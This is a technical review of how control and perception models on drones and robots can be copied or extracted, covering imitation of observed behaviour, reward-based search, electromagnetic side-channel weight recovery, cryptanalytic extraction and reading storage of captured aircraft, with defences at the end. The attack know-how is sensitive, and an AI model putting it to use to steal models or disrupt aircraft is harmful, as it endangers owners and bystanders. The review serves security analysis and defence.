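Chen and colleagues say they prove imitation and extraction equivalent. Their theorem assumes an attacker whose imitation algorithm keeps the action distance below some ε. It states that this attacker can extract the policy within the limits δ and ξ if the attacker searches the same class of policies as the victim did, the largest reward available on the steps where the two policies differ is below δ, and ξ ≤ ε.

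The result implies that a good enough imitator is a successful extractor, but not that every extraction is imitation, since someone could read the parameters from a memory card. The last condition also seems to have its inequality the wrong way round, since an imitator that stays within ε will stay within ξ if ε ≤ ξ. This makes no difference to the experiments, where the two are equal.

The condition on reward causes more trouble for drones. The condition works if rewards are never negative, because the rewards of two policies on any step can then differ by no more than the largest reward available. The reward function of Eschmann and colleagues, described earlier, gives at most 1.5 per step but subtracts 100 when the drone leaves its permitted range. At the edge of that range, a single wrong command could reduce the reward by about 100, while the theorem's limit would be 1.5.

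Chen and colleagues take the condition on the class of policies to mean that the attacker must use the victim's training algorithm. But strictly, the class is the set of functions a learner can choose from, and two different algorithms can search the same set. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the algorithm matters.

Of the proof's assumptions, the one with the largest practical effect is that the original and the copy choose actions for the same fixed sequence of states $s_1,\dots,s_T$. A copy that flies an aircraft creates its own sequence, because each action changes where the aircraft is when the copy chooses the next one.

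### Results from a simulated cart and a video game

The first evidence for copying policies this way came from Cart-Pole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 observations of policies trained with three common algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO). They assumed the attacker could see the victim's rewards and had a replica of its environment. They trained the copy first on the recordings and then in the replica.

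They wanted the copies as a means of attack. For each copy, they calculated small changes to the inputs that made it choose a different action, and then showed the same changed inputs to the original. The table gives the average number of changes per 500-step episode that also altered the original's action:

| Victim's training algorithm | 1,000 observations | 2,500 observations | 5,000 observations |
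|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3.3 | 78.2 | 175.1 |
| A2C | 21.6 | 151.5 | 156.4 |
| PPO | 74.7 | 113.0 | 173.9 |

More observations helped in every case, though by very different amounts. A camera taking 30 readings a second would collect 5,000 in under three minutes. But a drone's successive states are nearly identical, so three minutes of steady flight would contain far fewer than 5,000 distinct situations.

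In another test, Behzadan and Hsu used the copies to learn when to disturb the victim. An average of 6 to 11 disturbances per episode lowered its score by 478 to 491 points out of a possible 500. The test assumed that every disturbance would have its intended effect, so it shows only that the copies were useful for timing an attack. The copies had not trained long enough to master Cart-Pole themselves, so a drone's owner can't assume that a copy is harmless because it flies badly.

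Chen and colleagues dropped the assumption that the attacker knows how the victim learned. They trained 250 policies of their own for each of two environments, Cart-Pole and the video game Pong, using five algorithms. They then trained a classifier to identify the algorithm from a sequence of 200 actions. In Cart-Pole it was right 82.4% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. They split the data randomly by sequence, so sequences from one policy could appear in both the training and test sets, which may have inflated the score. In a cleaner test, on victims with different settings or an extra layer, the classifier still averaged between 71.6% and 80%.

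The researchers copied the victim using generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains two networks against each other. One imitates the victim, and the other is trained to distinguish the imitation from the victim's behaviour. If the copy earned too little reward, the researchers started again. In Cart-Pole, copies made with the victim's algorithm often reached the victim's full reward, while those made with a different algorithm rarely did. This supports the researchers' view that the algorithm matters, at least for this method and task. Copying takes about as much effort as training a new policy from scratch, and it needs an environment in which the copy can practise. It therefore saves a competitor little computing, but it does reproduce the victim's particular behaviour.

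The headline result of 97% fidelity also comes from Cart-Pole, for a policy trained with PPO. The researchers gave the original and the copy the same states, sampled 100 actions from each, and measured the difference between the two sets of action frequencies (the Jensen-Shannon divergence). The 97% is the share of states where this difference was below 0.05, not the share of identical decisions. With natural logarithms and the formula printed in the paper, an original that goes left half the time and a copy that goes left 70% of the time differ by about 0.04, so they would count as alike.

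The experiment's comparisons are more informative than the percentage. Comparing two samples of the original policy's behaviour gave results much like those from comparing the copy with the original. A separate policy, trained from scratch with the same algorithm, often behaved quite differently. The copy had therefore learned behaviour particular to the original, not just a good way to do the task.

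Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 adversarial inputs on each substitute policy for Pong and tried them on the victim policies. The success rate was higher when the substitute came from the same algorithm family as the victim, although victims trained with PPO resisted better than the others. Chen and colleagues also copied watermarked Cart-Pole policies trained with three algorithms. The copies performed normally but did not reproduce the watermark, a hidden behaviour meant to prove ownership.

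Neither Cart-Pole nor Pong is close to flying. Cart-Pole has two actions and Pong has six, while a quadrotor policy sets four continuous thrusts. Chen and colleagues expect their method to extend to robot navigation and motion control, but they did not test it on either.

### Starting from the reward instead of the recording

An attacker with very few observations can try to compensate with knowledge of how the owner trained the policy. Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, assume that the attacker knows the network's structure and can estimate, with some error, the expected return J(θ) for any set of parameters θ. They call this "side-channel information", but it amounts to approximate knowledge of the reward function and of how the machine moves, not leaked power or radio signals.

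Training usually moves uphill on J until it reaches a peak, where the slope is zero. The attacker can therefore look for all the peaks before seeing the victim act. The algorithm evaluates J on a uniform grid of parameters, fits a smooth function to the estimated slopes, and uses a constraint solver to list candidate parameters where the slope could be zero. If the assumptions hold, at least one candidate chooses actions within a tolerance ψ of the victim's in every state. The attacker then watches the victim and discards each candidate whose action differs from the observed one by more than ψ.

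Sajid and colleagues tried this on two simulated tasks, an inverted pendulum and a car that has to build up enough speed to leave a valley. They watched 150 samples from the victim in each of 25 runs:

| | Pendulum | Car in a valley |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance ψ | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Candidates before observation | 2,047 | 9,136 |
| Average left after 150 samples | 4.24 | 6.13 |
| Range over the 25 runs | 1 to 13 | 2 to 23 |

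The best remaining candidate for the pendulum stayed within 0.037 of the victim's action across a random sample of all states. The result for the car is weaker than the reduction in candidates suggests. In the standard version of that task, the action runs from −1 to 1, so a tolerance of 0.55 is more than a quarter of the full range. One run left three candidates that all matched the victim along the observed path. One of them exceeded the tolerance elsewhere, but the attacker could not tell which one from that run.

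The method becomes impractical as the policy grows. A uniform grid with k values for each of l parameters has $k^l$ points, so 10 values for each of 10 parameters give 10 billion points. If simulating the flights for one point took a millisecond, the whole grid would take nearly four months. The 2,084-parameter policy of Eschmann and colleagues would need about $10^{627}$ points even with two values per parameter. An attacker can use a sparser sample, but the error margin on the slopes then widens and the solver has to accept more candidates.

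Errors in the estimated return, J, also grow when the attacker uses it to calculate the slope. If the estimate of J can be wrong by m, the slope can be wrong by 2m/c, where c is the distance between the two points the attacker compares. Sajid and colleagues used c = 0.05, so the slope can be wrong by 40m.

Real training doesn't always end at a peak either, because developers often stop when a policy is good enough. Eschmann and colleagues trained their final policy to imitate 1,000 teachers, and such a policy need not lie at a peak of any reward function. In either case, a list of peaks may not include the victim's policy. Keeping the reward function private would still make the search harder, especially for a small controller.

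### Watching a controller from outside

Outside neural network research, engineers have studied the related problem of recovering a control rule from the motion it produces. A one-dimensional example shows what an observer can learn this way.

A vehicle is at a distance x from its target, and each command u changes that distance according to $x' = x + 0.1u$. The observer knows this equation and suspects that the controller follows the rule $u = -Kx$, where the gain K sets how strongly it reacts. Substituting the rule gives

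$$x' = (1 - 0.1K)\,x$$

The observer measures errors of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. Each error is 0.8 times the previous one, so 1 − 0.1K = 0.8 and K = 2. Three positions are enough to determine the rule, provided that the observer was right about its form.

The estimated gain depends heavily on the known equation. If a command moved the vehicle half as far as the observer believed, the same positions would imply a gain of 4. The estimate is also sensitive to noise. If the observer had measured 0.82 instead of 0.8 on the second reading, the first two positions would have given a gain of 1.8, so an error of 0.02 in position becomes an error of 0.2 in the gain.

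The three positions also do not show what the controller does at larger distances. It might never command more than 2 units in either direction. From a distance of 5, the simple rule would command −10 and bring the vehicle to 4, while the limited rule would command −2 and bring it to 4.8. Both rules fit the recording perfectly. So would a rule that behaves differently only near an obstacle, in strong wind or with a low battery, if none of these conditions occurred during the recording.

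Qu, He and Duan (2023), in *Observation-based Optimal Control Law Learning with LQR Reconstruction*, solve the general version for a linear-quadratic regulator, a controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared effort. For an agent with constant gain, they estimate a matrix $\hat{A}^c$ that describes how the state changes from one moment to the next, and recover the gain as

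$$\hat{K} = B^{\dagger}\,(A - \hat{A}^c)$$

A describes how the state would change with no command, and $B^\dagger$ converts a change in state back into the command that caused it. In the example above, A is 1, $\hat{A}^c$ is 0.8 and $B^\dagger$ is 10. The error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as many samples halve it. If the gain changes during the journey, the observer also has to estimate the target, the weights and how far ahead the agent plans. Qu and colleagues tested predictions of an agent's future commands in simulations and on a robot platform they built.

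Their observer knows A and B exactly, can reconstruct every state variable from the measurements, and knows that the controller is of this type. A quadrotor's motion is only approximately linear near hover, and its state would include tilt and rotation rate as well as position and velocity. The method suits a conventional controller better than a trained policy. Most drones in service still use conventional motor control, so that layer may be the easiest for an observer to reconstruct, but much of it is already public in open-source autopilots.

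#### Learning from a robot's reactions

An observer can also provoke a robot into behaviour that is useful to learn from. In *Learning-based Intelligent Attack against Mobile Robots with Obstacle-avoidance*, Li, He and colleagues (2019) had an attacking robot pose as an obstacle and learn how another robot avoided it. This early version assumed noise-free observation and reported only simulations. The final version allows for random measurement errors and adds tests with real robots. It appeared in a robotics journal in 2022, according to the project page, *Intelligent Physical Attack Against Mobile Robots*.

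In the final version, the attacker knows neither the victim's avoidance rule nor its destination. It approaches the victim from different positions and records each reaction. After passing the obstacle, the victim turns back towards its goal, and the attacker estimates the destination as the point where several of these paths would meet. The attacker then trains a regression model to predict the avoidance movements. The method treats the rule as an unknown function, whether a programmer wrote it or a network learned it, but assumes that the reaction depends only on the present situation.

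The physical tests used wheeled robots less than 20 centimetres wide in an area of 5 by 3 metres. From 200 recorded pairs, Li and colleagues estimated the victim's detection range at 73 centimetres (the true value was 65) and its destination to within about 8 centimetres. The learned model had a mean directional accuracy of 0.91 and a typical error of 17 centimetres, about the width of the robot. The model was accurate enough for the attacker to drive the victim to a chosen spot in the two attack runs they describe in detail, though two runs are too few to establish a success rate.

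Cameras on the laboratory ceiling tracked each robot's position by reading a coded pattern on its roof. The attacker could also move twice as fast as the victim. Someone trying the same with a drone outdoors would have to measure its position in three dimensions, in wind, and keep up with it. The experiment still shows that an attacker can usefully predict one behaviour without copying the whole system.

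#### Inferring what a team is doing

The task is easier if the observer has a list of the possible behaviours. *Inferring and Learning Multi-Robot Policies from Observations* (Pierpaoli, Ravichandar and colleagues, 2019) studies five robots that switch between five known controllers, such as following a leader or forming a circle. For each controller, the observer runs a filter that predicts how the team would move if that controller were active. The observer then assigns higher probability to controllers whose predictions better fit the noisy observations. In simulation, the observer identified the right controller as long as the team didn't switch too quickly.

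The researchers then trained a network to choose among the same controllers from the inferred labels. It performed comparably to the original on ground robots defending an area against intruders. They designed the method to teach robots rather than to steal from them, and the learning team started with the same library of controllers. An adversary might also have the controllers already if a drone swarm were built from published formation algorithms. The selection rule would then be the valuable secret, and the swarm would reveal part of it with every change of formation.

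Li, He and colleagues (2021), in *Sneak Attack against Mobile Robotic Networks under Formation Control*, assume the observer starts with less information. Their attacker sees only part of a formation, infers which robots respond to which, and uses this to take one robot's place. They tested the attack in simulations.

### Drones and vision-language-action models

None of the copying experiments described so far used a flying drone. There is also little evidence on copying vision-language-action models, which take camera images and written instructions and output a robot's movements. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects 58 records of attacks on robots that use such models or related ones, up to August 2026. It sorts the attacks into twelve groups by the part of the system that the adversary first compromises, from training data to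 motor commands, and none of the groups is for copying the model. The survey does cite work called VLALeaks, but that work showed a different kind of leak, of information about whether particular examples were in a model's training data.

We can't tell from the survey whether anyone has extracted such a model. Liu and colleagues describe their collection as a snapshot, and it excludes most small flight policies because they have no language component. They also warn that the number of papers on an attack shows how much attention researchers give it, not how dangerous it is. Drone owners can reasonably take the ground-robot and simulator results as a sign that copying is possible, but they have no measured success rate for drones.

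### How small errors grow

A copy that agrees with the original 99% of the time may still fly badly. Liu and colleagues point out that a small error at one step can change the next observation and grow over a long sequence. A copy that turns slightly too late may lose sight of the person it is following, and the recordings may not show what the original does in that situation.

The standard bound in imitation learning puts a limit on the damage. Suppose a flight has T steps and a policy can lose at most 1 point at each. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the copy would disagree at step t of the original's flight. In the worst case, the first disagreement ruins every step from then on, so a disagreement at step t costs at most T − t + 1. The expected extra loss is therefore at most

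$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

where ε is the average disagreement per step. With 1% disagreement over 100 steps, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which is everything the flight could lose. It guarantees nothing. For a policy that acts 50 times a second, 100 steps is only two seconds.

The bound must be this loose because an average doesn't show when in the flight the errors occur. A copy that always gets the first step wrong and every other step right has an average disagreement of 1%, but it might never take off. If the disagreements were spread evenly, the left-hand sum would be 50.5, about half the maximum. If they were also independent, about 37% of flights would contain no disagreements.

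A real copy can do much better than the worst case, because feedback corrects many small mistakes. In the one-dimensional example, a copy with a gain of 1.8 instead of 2 issues a slightly wrong command at every step, so its fidelity is zero if only exact matches count. But its error shrinks from 1 to 0.82 to 0.67 and continues to fall, so it reaches the target almost as quickly as the original. Fidelity for continuous commands is therefore meaningful only with a stated tolerance, such as the ψ of Sajid and colleagues.

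How much compounding errors protect an owner depends on what the attacker wants. A counterfeit drone has to fly whole missions without corrections from the original, so its errors can accumulate. An attacker who only wants to predict the original's next move can correct the prediction with each new observation. An attacker who designs misleading inputs needs the copy to resemble the original only near the moment of attack, which fits Behzadan and Hsu's finding that unfinished copies were already useful. An owner should therefore ask for a copy's error over both one step and a full flight, and not accept one as evidence of the other.

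### What a bystander cannot see

Chen and colleagues, Behzadan and Hsu, and Sajid and colleagues all gave their attackers the policy's exact inputs and outputs, but someone watching a drone from the ground has neither. How much information is missing depends on the component. The following comparison is an estimate based on the designs described earlier, not a measurement.

| Component | Inputs a bystander can reconstruct | Outputs a bystander can infer |
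|---|---|---|
| Policy that sets rotor thrust from the drone's state | Position and speed, and perhaps tilt from nearby | The resulting motion, not the four thrusts |
| Planner that uses a depth image | An approximate image, with a laser scan of the same place | Much of the planned trajectory |
| Tracker that follows a person | A similar scene from a different viewpoint | Rough position and size of the box, from the drone's heading and distance |
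| Classifier that judges landing pads | The pad's appearance, but not the exact pixels | One yes or no per approach |

An observer learns the least per flight from the classifier. A thousand landings provide at most a thousand yes-or-no answers, or 125 bytes, compared with 61 megabytes of parameters in the model of Ahmari and colleagues. The attacker doesn't have to recover all of those parameters from observation, since most came from a network anyone can download, but would still learn little about which details of an image changed the decision. Similarly, an observer can infer the size of the tracker's box from the drone's distance to the person, but not which pixels led the tracker to draw it that size.

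Some policies also have a memory. The policy of Eschmann and colleagues uses a recurrent layer to adapt to the particular quadrotor it is flying, so it can respond differently to the same state on two occasions. The obstacle-avoidance study and Sajid and colleagues both assume that a policy always responds to the same state in the same way. To copy a policy with memory, an observer would need an unbroken recording, not just separate moments.

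Rare situations are missing from most recordings. If an emergency manoeuvre occurs in one flight in a thousand, an observer who watches a hundred flights has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A copy trained on those flights might match the original almost perfectly on ordinary routes but behave arbitrarily in the emergency. This limits both counterfeiters and attackers who hope to exploit the emergency behaviour. It is less of an obstacle to someone who only wants to predict where the drone will be next on a normal delivery.

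The bystander also can't query the drone at will, so they can't use the most direct remedy for compounding errors, which is to let the student model make mistakes and then query the drone for the action it would take from there.

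## Estimating what can be recovered from a captured or purchased aircraft

Someone who holds the aircraft can query it as often as they like. On a bench, they can show it the same landing pad a thousand times, changing one detail each time, and record every output. They can also open it, take measurements while it computes, and read its storage.

What an attacker can recover depends partly on how they obtained the drone. A purchased drone is intact and replaceable, and it carries the models the manufacturer ships to every customer. A captured drone may be damaged, but it also carries whatever its operator loaded for the mission, such as maps and target lists, and anything it learned in flight.

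### What possession adds to observation

Someone who holds the drone can stage rare situations that a bystander would have to wait for, for instance by giving the computer a false low-battery reading. The holder can also restart a policy that has a memory, so that it processes each new input from the same internal state. This removes one of the main obstacles an observer on the ground faces in copying such a policy.

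An attacker who has the aircraft can also collect far more answers. On a bench, a landing-pad classifier that handles 30 images a second would give 2.6 million yes-or-no answers a day, or at most 324 kilobytes of information. A bystander who watches a thousand landings gets at most 125 bytes. Even on the bench, collecting as much data as the 61 megabytes of parameters in Ahmari and colleagues' classifier would take about six months. But a copy that makes the same decisions doesn't need every parameter, and a confidence score or bounding-box coordinates carry more information than a yes or no.

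Repetition also reduces noise. If each measurement has an independent random error, averaging a million measurements makes the error a thousand times smaller. Physical measurements of a running chip depend on this averaging.

*SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) reviews model extraction from phones and other small devices. It sorts attacks by the source of the information: the application's files, the device's memory, signals that pass between its components or leak from them, or the model's answers to queries. The table applies these groups to drones, splits the query group in two, and lists the routes that can yield the most first.

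| Route | What it can yield | What it requires | Where researchers or investigators have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading stored files | Exact weights, architecture, maps and target lists | Readable storage and knowledge of the file formats | Phone apps; maps and target code from an attack drone |
| Reading memory while the model runs | Exact weights, even if the stored file is encrypted | A working computer and control over its software | Phone apps |
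| Calculating weights from precise answers | Weights that give the same outputs | A small network of a suitable type, with exact inputs and outputs | Image classifiers outside drones |
| Measuring physical leakage | Architecture and some exact weights | A working computer, laboratory equipment and days of recording | Nvidia boards on a bench |
| Training a copy on chosen inputs | A behavioural copy | A working computer and a way to record its decisions | Mostly image classifiers outside drones |

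The order would be different if it were based on difficulty alone, because training a copy takes less specialist skill than measuring a chip and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

### Reading files and memory

Evidence from phones suggests that many developers leave their models unprotected. In a 2019 study that Nayan and colleagues describe, researchers unpacked 16,500 Android apps and found 211 deep-learning models. Developers had obfuscated 39.2% of the models and encrypted 19.2%, and the researchers could read the rest directly. A later study of three app stores found that 34% to 76% of models had no protection, depending on the store.

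Encrypting a model file protects it only until the model runs, because an ordinary processor needs the decrypted weights in memory. Researchers recovered one set of models from memory despite three layers of encryption. Some developers also shipped the decryption key in the same package as the model.

Nayan and colleagues point out that an attacker who has the model file must also work out what its inputs and outputs mean to use it. For example, the policy of Hwangbo and colleagues takes 18 numbers as input, and its 5,636 parameters would be of little use to someone who didn't know the order and units of those inputs. On a captured drone, however, the software that prepares the inputs is probably on the same computer.

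Sometimes an attacker only needs to identify the model. The study of three app stores found one model in more than 80 apps. If a drone runs an unmodified published tracker, anyone who recognises the tracker can download its weights. The FlyTrap tests suggest that just knowing which tracker a drone uses would help someone plan an input attack.

The review also found many published attacks hard to repeat. Its table lists 25 attacks. Ten had public code, and Nayan and colleagues reproduced eight. They reproduced two of the 14 that use signals inside or leaking from a device. They doubted that such attacks were practical, because the attacker often has to run software beside the victim's or share its memory, and might be noticed. This objection is weaker for a captured drone, because its operator is no longer there to notice the attack.

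Some extraction methods don't transfer easily to drones for other reasons. In one attack in the review, researchers recovered a whole model by recording the traffic between a computer's processor and its separate graphics card. A Jetson has both on one chip, so there is no such connection to record.

### The Molniya case

The clearest public example of investigators reading an autonomous drone's computer comes from the war in Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. *The New York Times* published the findings of Ukrainian officials and forensic investigators on 24 August.

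According to the summary in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the officials said the drone's Nvidia computer was not encrypted. Experts could view the terrain images that helped it stay on course and examine code showing which kinds of targets it had been trained to attack. They believe that an operator sent the drone towards the gas station and that the drone then chose its final target, probably propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone failed to get around a nearby building.

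Some of this has outside support. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the recovered hardware was its Jetson Orin. The reporters saw the wreckage of two such drones, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The account of what the computer contained comes from the Ukrainian officials and experts.

DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) goes further and describes readable code "showing a propane-tank classifier". However, object detectors usually come with a list of category names, which shows what the drone looks for but not how the classifier recognises it. None of Meduza, The Insider or DroneXL reports that investigators recovered the weights, ran the model or made a working copy.

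The model may have been recoverable from the drones. Investigators found no antennas on them, so the model must have been on board, and unencrypted storage would not have protected the file if it had survived the crash. But this is an inference, and a readable module doesn't show that the file was complete.

The maps and the target code were valuable on their own. Terrain images can reveal where an operator plans to fly, and a target list can show which sites need protection. An owner estimating the damage from losing a drone should list this mission data separately from the models, because reading it takes less work than getting a stolen model to run.

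Hardware alone reveals much less. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reports a Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile but says only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI. Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (2026) reports a firmer conclusion about the drones tested in Zaporizhzhia between May and July. Investigators who analysed the chip determined that the drones left the decision to strike entirely to the computer.

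#### A Russian claim about the Hornet

In December 2026, Dmitry Kuzyakin, a Russian drone designer, claimed that engineers had studied the computer of the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses. He said they made it fly simulated missions, in which it found and destroyed targets, until they understood how it worked. He also said they had gained access to its protocols and data libraries. Mironov (2026) reported these claims for the Russian state outlet Vesti in *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"*.

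If true, this would be a good example of what possession adds, since engineers can use a simulator to present any situation as often as they like. But the claim comes from one side in a war, and Mironov's report mentions no working copy of a model. In October the same designer had said that the Hornet used preset algorithms for navigation and recognition instead of "smart AI", according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). The military commentator Yuri Knutov, cited in Lenta.ru's *В России высказались о копировании технологий США* (2026), expects the hack to allow copying of American technology, but this is a forecast, not a report that anyone has done so.

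### Weights from electromagnetic leakage

A chip running a model slightly changes the electromagnetic field around it as it does the arithmetic, even if the owner has encrypted the model's file. Earlier attacks had used side channels like this to recover a network's architecture from a GPU, the type of processor that runs most large networks. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) also recovered weights from two Nvidia boards, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano.

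The boards were on a laboratory bench, but they are relevant to drones because Wing's delivery drones carry a version of the Orin Nano. The networks also ran through TensorRT, the tool that Riss and colleagues used to prepare their insulator detector.

The method works because a chip can't add up a long sum all at once. It multiplies inputs by weights and adds the products in stages:

$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j$$

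If the attacker knows the input $x_j$ and the previous sum $s_{j-1}$, the only unknown is the weight $w_j$. The attacker can test which value best explains the signal over many recordings. A 16-bit weight between −5 and 5 has 35,330 possible values. Guessing nine such weights one at a time takes about 318,000 guesses, compared with about $10^{41}$ for guessing them together. The Orin Nano, which used 8-bit weights, adds as many as four products at a time, so the attacker has to guess several weights together.

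| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit whole numbers |
| Time to record the signals | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align the recordings | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| What the attacker needs to know about the inputs | Their values | Their values, and the ability to choose them |

These times are for a board that processes one image at a time. When the Orin Nano processed 16 at a time, recording and alignment took five days.

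Horvath and colleagues recovered the weights of a kernel, one of the small filters that make up a convolutional layer, rather than a whole model. They targeted the first two convolutional layers of a version of EfficientNet, a widely used image classifier. They assumed that the attacker knew the architecture and had an identical board to practise on. They also removed the boards' heatsinks and cooled the boards with an external fan. On a working drone, other programs might be using the same GPU, which would probably make the signal harder to read.

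The researchers conclude that attacks on moderate-size models are well within the reach of well-resourced adversaries. At six minutes per weight, a network with 5,636 parameters would take 23 days. The landing-pad classifier of Ahmari and colleagues, which has 15.2 million parameters, would take about 174 years on one machine or two months on a thousand. These figures assume that every layer leaks as clearly as the ones in the experiment. The attacker would also have to recover the layers in order, because each layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs, and mistakes in one layer could carry into later ones.

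A survey of side channels in AI hardware, *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), describes the attacker in this experiment as someone who can feed the model chosen inputs, but Horvath and colleagues required this only for 8-bit weights. So preventing a captured drone from accepting artificial images would not protect 16-bit weights if the attacker could find out exactly what the camera had recorded.

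Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access to the boards. That advice is reasonable for a computer in a locked room, but a drone operator may be unable to follow it if the aircraft comes down on someone else's land.

### Exact weights from precise answers

In some cases an attacker can calculate a network's weights from its answers alone. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats this as a codebreaking problem, with the weights as the secret. The method applies to networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a graph of its output has one sharp bend.

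A network with one input and one ReLU unit shows why this reveals the weights:

$$f(x) = 3\max(0,\; 2x-1) + 0.5$$

The output stays at 0.5 until x reaches 0.5, and then rises by 6 for each unit of x. An outsider who measured the position of the bend and the slopes on either side could write

$$g(x) = 6\max(0,\; x-0.5) + 0.5$$

The original has weights 2 and 3 and the copy has weights 1 and 6, but the two functions give the same output for every input. No query can distinguish them, so "exact" recovery means finding weights that produce the same function, even if the numbers differ.

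With several inputs, the slope along each input changes at the bend in proportion to the unit's weight for that input, so the changes show the relative sizes of the weights. In a deep network, the outputs contain bends from every layer, and it is much harder to work out which unit caused each one.

Carlini and colleagues recovered a network of about 4,000 parameters with about 370,000 queries, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than a trillionth. Extracting a 100,000-parameter network trained to recognise handwritten digits took about 3 million queries and less than an hour. Three million queries would take about 25 hours at the 30 milliseconds per image that Scaleout reported for a small detector on a Jetson, so the number of queries needed would not protect a small model on a captured drone.

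*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. The number of queries and the computing time it needs grow polynomially with the size of the network rather than exponentially.

The flight policy of Hwangbo and colleagues is well within this range by size, but the method also requires ReLU units and a network that always produces the same output for the same input. The policy of Eschmann and colleagues has a recurrent layer, and such layers usually use smooth functions instead of ReLU, as do many modern object detectors.

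#### Rounded outputs and bare decisions

The method also needs very precise numbers. To measure a slope, an attacker compares the outputs at two nearby inputs, a distance h apart. If the drone rounds its outputs to the nearest multiple of r, each reading can be wrong by r/2, so the slope can be wrong by

$$\frac{r/2 + r/2}{h} = \frac{r}{h}$$

With outputs rounded to 0.01 and inputs 0.001 apart, the error in the estimated slope could be as large as 10, which is more than the slope of 6 in the example. Spacing the inputs 0.1 apart would reduce the maximum error to 0.1. But in a network with thousands of units, a step that large might cross several bends and mix their effects.

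Rounding is not a complete defence. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026), on extracting information from networks with several outputs, cites a paper in whose title Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja warn that rounding "is not a free defense" against this type of extraction. Drones normally use networks with several outputs, since a policy may set four thrusts at once.

An attacker learns less when they can see only the model's decision. Suppose the drone lands whenever f(x) in the example exceeds 2. The attacker can find that the decision changes at x = 0.75, but countless other functions would change at the same point. If the model has many inputs, the boundary between the two decisions is a surface whose shape reveals more about the weights, but the attacker needs many queries to trace it.

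*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presents an attack that recovers ReLU networks from decisions alone. The number of queries grows roughly as

$$d_0 \times 2^n \times \log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

where $d_0$ is the number of inputs, n the number of units and ε the precision that the attacker wants. Each additional unit doubles the cost. Ten units contribute a factor of 1,024, while the 128 hidden units in a network the size of Hwangbo and colleagues' policy would contribute about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

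Carlini, Shamir and others later published a method for the same setting, which they described as polynomial. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) questions that description. An owner can't rely on the exponential formula as a guarantee, because it gives the work required for one attack, not the minimum for all attacks.

#### Why large perception models are harder

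A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million numbers, 400 times as many as an input to the classifier that Canales-Martínez and colleagues attacked. An attacker who holds pictures in front of the camera can't control those numbers exactly, because the lens, the lighting and the camera's own processing all change them. The drone's software may also resize the image before the network receives it and discard uncertain detection boxes afterwards. An attacker who can reach a small flight policy only through the sensors has a similar problem, because a Kalman filter combines the readings before the policy uses them.

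An attacker can avoid these difficulties by sending exact numbers straight to the network and reading its raw outputs. But anyone with that much control over the drone's computer can often more simply read the weights from its storage or memory. Exact recovery from queries is therefore most relevant when secure hardware hides the weights but still returns precise outputs.

A large perception model may also contain less secret information than its size suggests. An attacker who recognised a public base network, such as the one in Ahmari and colleagues' classifier, would need to recover only the layers the owner had changed or added.

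## Limiting, detecting and proving the copying of a model

A defence against one way of copying a model usually leaves the others open. For example, encrypting a drone's storage protects its memory card, but people can still film its flights unless the owner adds another defence, such as an unpredictable flight path. Owners therefore have to choose defences for each way of copying separately, and some of these reduce speed, battery life or safety.

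### Protecting a captured aircraft

Encrypted storage is the protection with the least overhead. Nayan and colleagues found that AES, the standard cipher, took 0.05 seconds to encrypt a one-megabyte model on a Pixel 6 phone and 0.02 seconds to decrypt it. At that rate, decrypting the 61-megabyte landing-pad classifier of Ahmari and colleagues would take 1.2 seconds. The drone normally decrypts the model once, before take-off. If its computer restarts while the drone is flying at 20 metres per second, the drone travels at least 24 metres before the model is ready.

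This protection ends when the model starts, because the decrypted weights then stay in memory throughout the flight. Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, would avoid this, but Nayan and colleagues consider it far too slow for practical use. Reading a model out of memory isn't always easy, though. The same researchers tried it on ten encrypted models from phone apps and recovered none that was complete and useful. Some obstacles were specific to phones, such as banking apps that required a local account before they would run the model, whereas a drone runs its models whenever it flies.

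Other measures protect the key or the memory. The drawbacks and failures in this table follow from how each measure works, not from tests on drones.

| Measure | How it works | Cost in flight | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Nobody can read the model file without a key | A delay after any restart | The key is on the aircraft too, or the attacker reads the memory of a running computer |
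| Secure boot | The processor starts only software that carries the owner's signature | A slightly longer restart | The signed software has a flaw, or the signature doesn't cover the model |
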